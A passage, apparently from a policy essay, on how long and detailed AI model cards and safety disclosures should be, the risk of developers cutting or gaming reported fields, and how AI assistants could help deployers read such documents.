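Having to write something down can also change behaviour before anyone reads it. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) reports that some chemical companies reduced their pollution when they had to disclose it, before the public or the press had responded. Fung and colleagues note that others only changed how they estimated their emissions. The benefit should be greatest for fields that force a developer to measure something. A warning that a model "may generate harmful content" requires no measurement, so cutting it would lose little. If the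 developer has measured nothing, a short admission of that can still be useful. In Boyd's experiment, a plain "No" unsettled an engineer.

A published statement can matter legally even if no customer ever sees it. Under Anthropic's proposal, an employee who knew the company was lying about its safety framework could report it with the protection of existing whistleblower laws. But length can weaken a developer's legal position. Chae and colleagues point out that US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had notice of them. A developer who wants users to obey a restriction should therefore put it where they can't easily miss it.

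Developers can keep a record for later disputes without showing all of it to every reader, or even publishing it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave dangerous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The same arrangement could work for details left out only because of their length, although somebody would have to pay the independent body to check them.

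A harder objection to answer is that developers will cut what embarrasses them. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. Cuts made in good faith can also do harm. OpenAI's report mentioned that its virology test had one correct answer per question. An editor shortening the report might well have removed that detail as a technicality, and readers would have lost a clue that the equal scores could be misleading.

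Letting outsiders choose the fields only partly solves this, because companies concentrate on whatever they have to report. Weil and colleagues note that hospitals required to disclose some aspects of patient safety may let other risks grow, or turn away high-risk patients who would worsen their figures. A short list of fields is easier to game than a long one. The safest compromise is a short version with fields chosen by its readers, linked to a full version that anyone can check. This saves readers time but gives the developer more to write.

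### AI assistants as readers

The case for shorter documents depends on people having to read them themselves. Bakos and colleagues concluded that shoppers could reach licences easily enough, and that the obstacle was reading and understanding them. An AI assistant can make both easier. It can also go through fifty forms as readily as one, which weakens the argument that there are too many documents as well as the argument that they are too long.

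Two examples from 2025 and 2026, Wan and colleagues' AI agent and the linked summaries of the Mythos Preview card, suggest that assistants can find much, but not all, of the relevant information. Neither shows a deployer making a better decision with an assistant's help, because Wan and colleagues were scoring companies and the summaries were a reference work.

Somebody also has to ask the assistant a question, and a housing association that never thinks about short messages won't ask whether RepairSort can handle them. The association could instead give the assistant a standing instruction to compare every new or amended card with a description of how the association uses the product, and to send any conflict to the person who can stop the upgrade. That would satisfy Fung and colleagues' condition, because the information would arrive as part of a decision the association already makes.

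The same approach could help the clinicians in the calculation above. If an assistant displayed the validation entry for one alert in 50, clinicians would see it 400 times a year. At the same 5% chance of changing a decision, the expected benefit would rise from $500 to $10,000, nearly as much as the committee's. But the chance may be lower, because clinicians who look up an entry probably already have doubts, and those shown one unprompted may dismiss it. At 0.5%, the benefit would be only $1,000, and clinicians would have extra messages to close.

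Assistants can't supply what the developer left out. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 describes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so neither a person nor a program can tell from it whether the questions required reasoning or only recall. Some details become meaningful only alongside other sources. To see the problem with o3's virology score, an assistant would have had to connect the words "single select" in OpenAI's report with a recommendation that the test's makers published later. A program could do this by rechecking old cards against new research, which few people would have the patience to do. Because software can read long reports with little effort, it makes detailed reports such as those under STREAM more useful, as long as developers include the details.

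It will also make access logs harder to interpret. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame prepare the securities regulator's logs for study by removing visits by robots and other irrelevant entries, then combining the rest into daily totals, which reduces more than 15 billion records to about 220 million. A model hub that cleaned its logs in the same way would discard a visit by an assistant checking a card for a hospital committee, but if it kept every automated visit, it would also count programs that were only copying the site.
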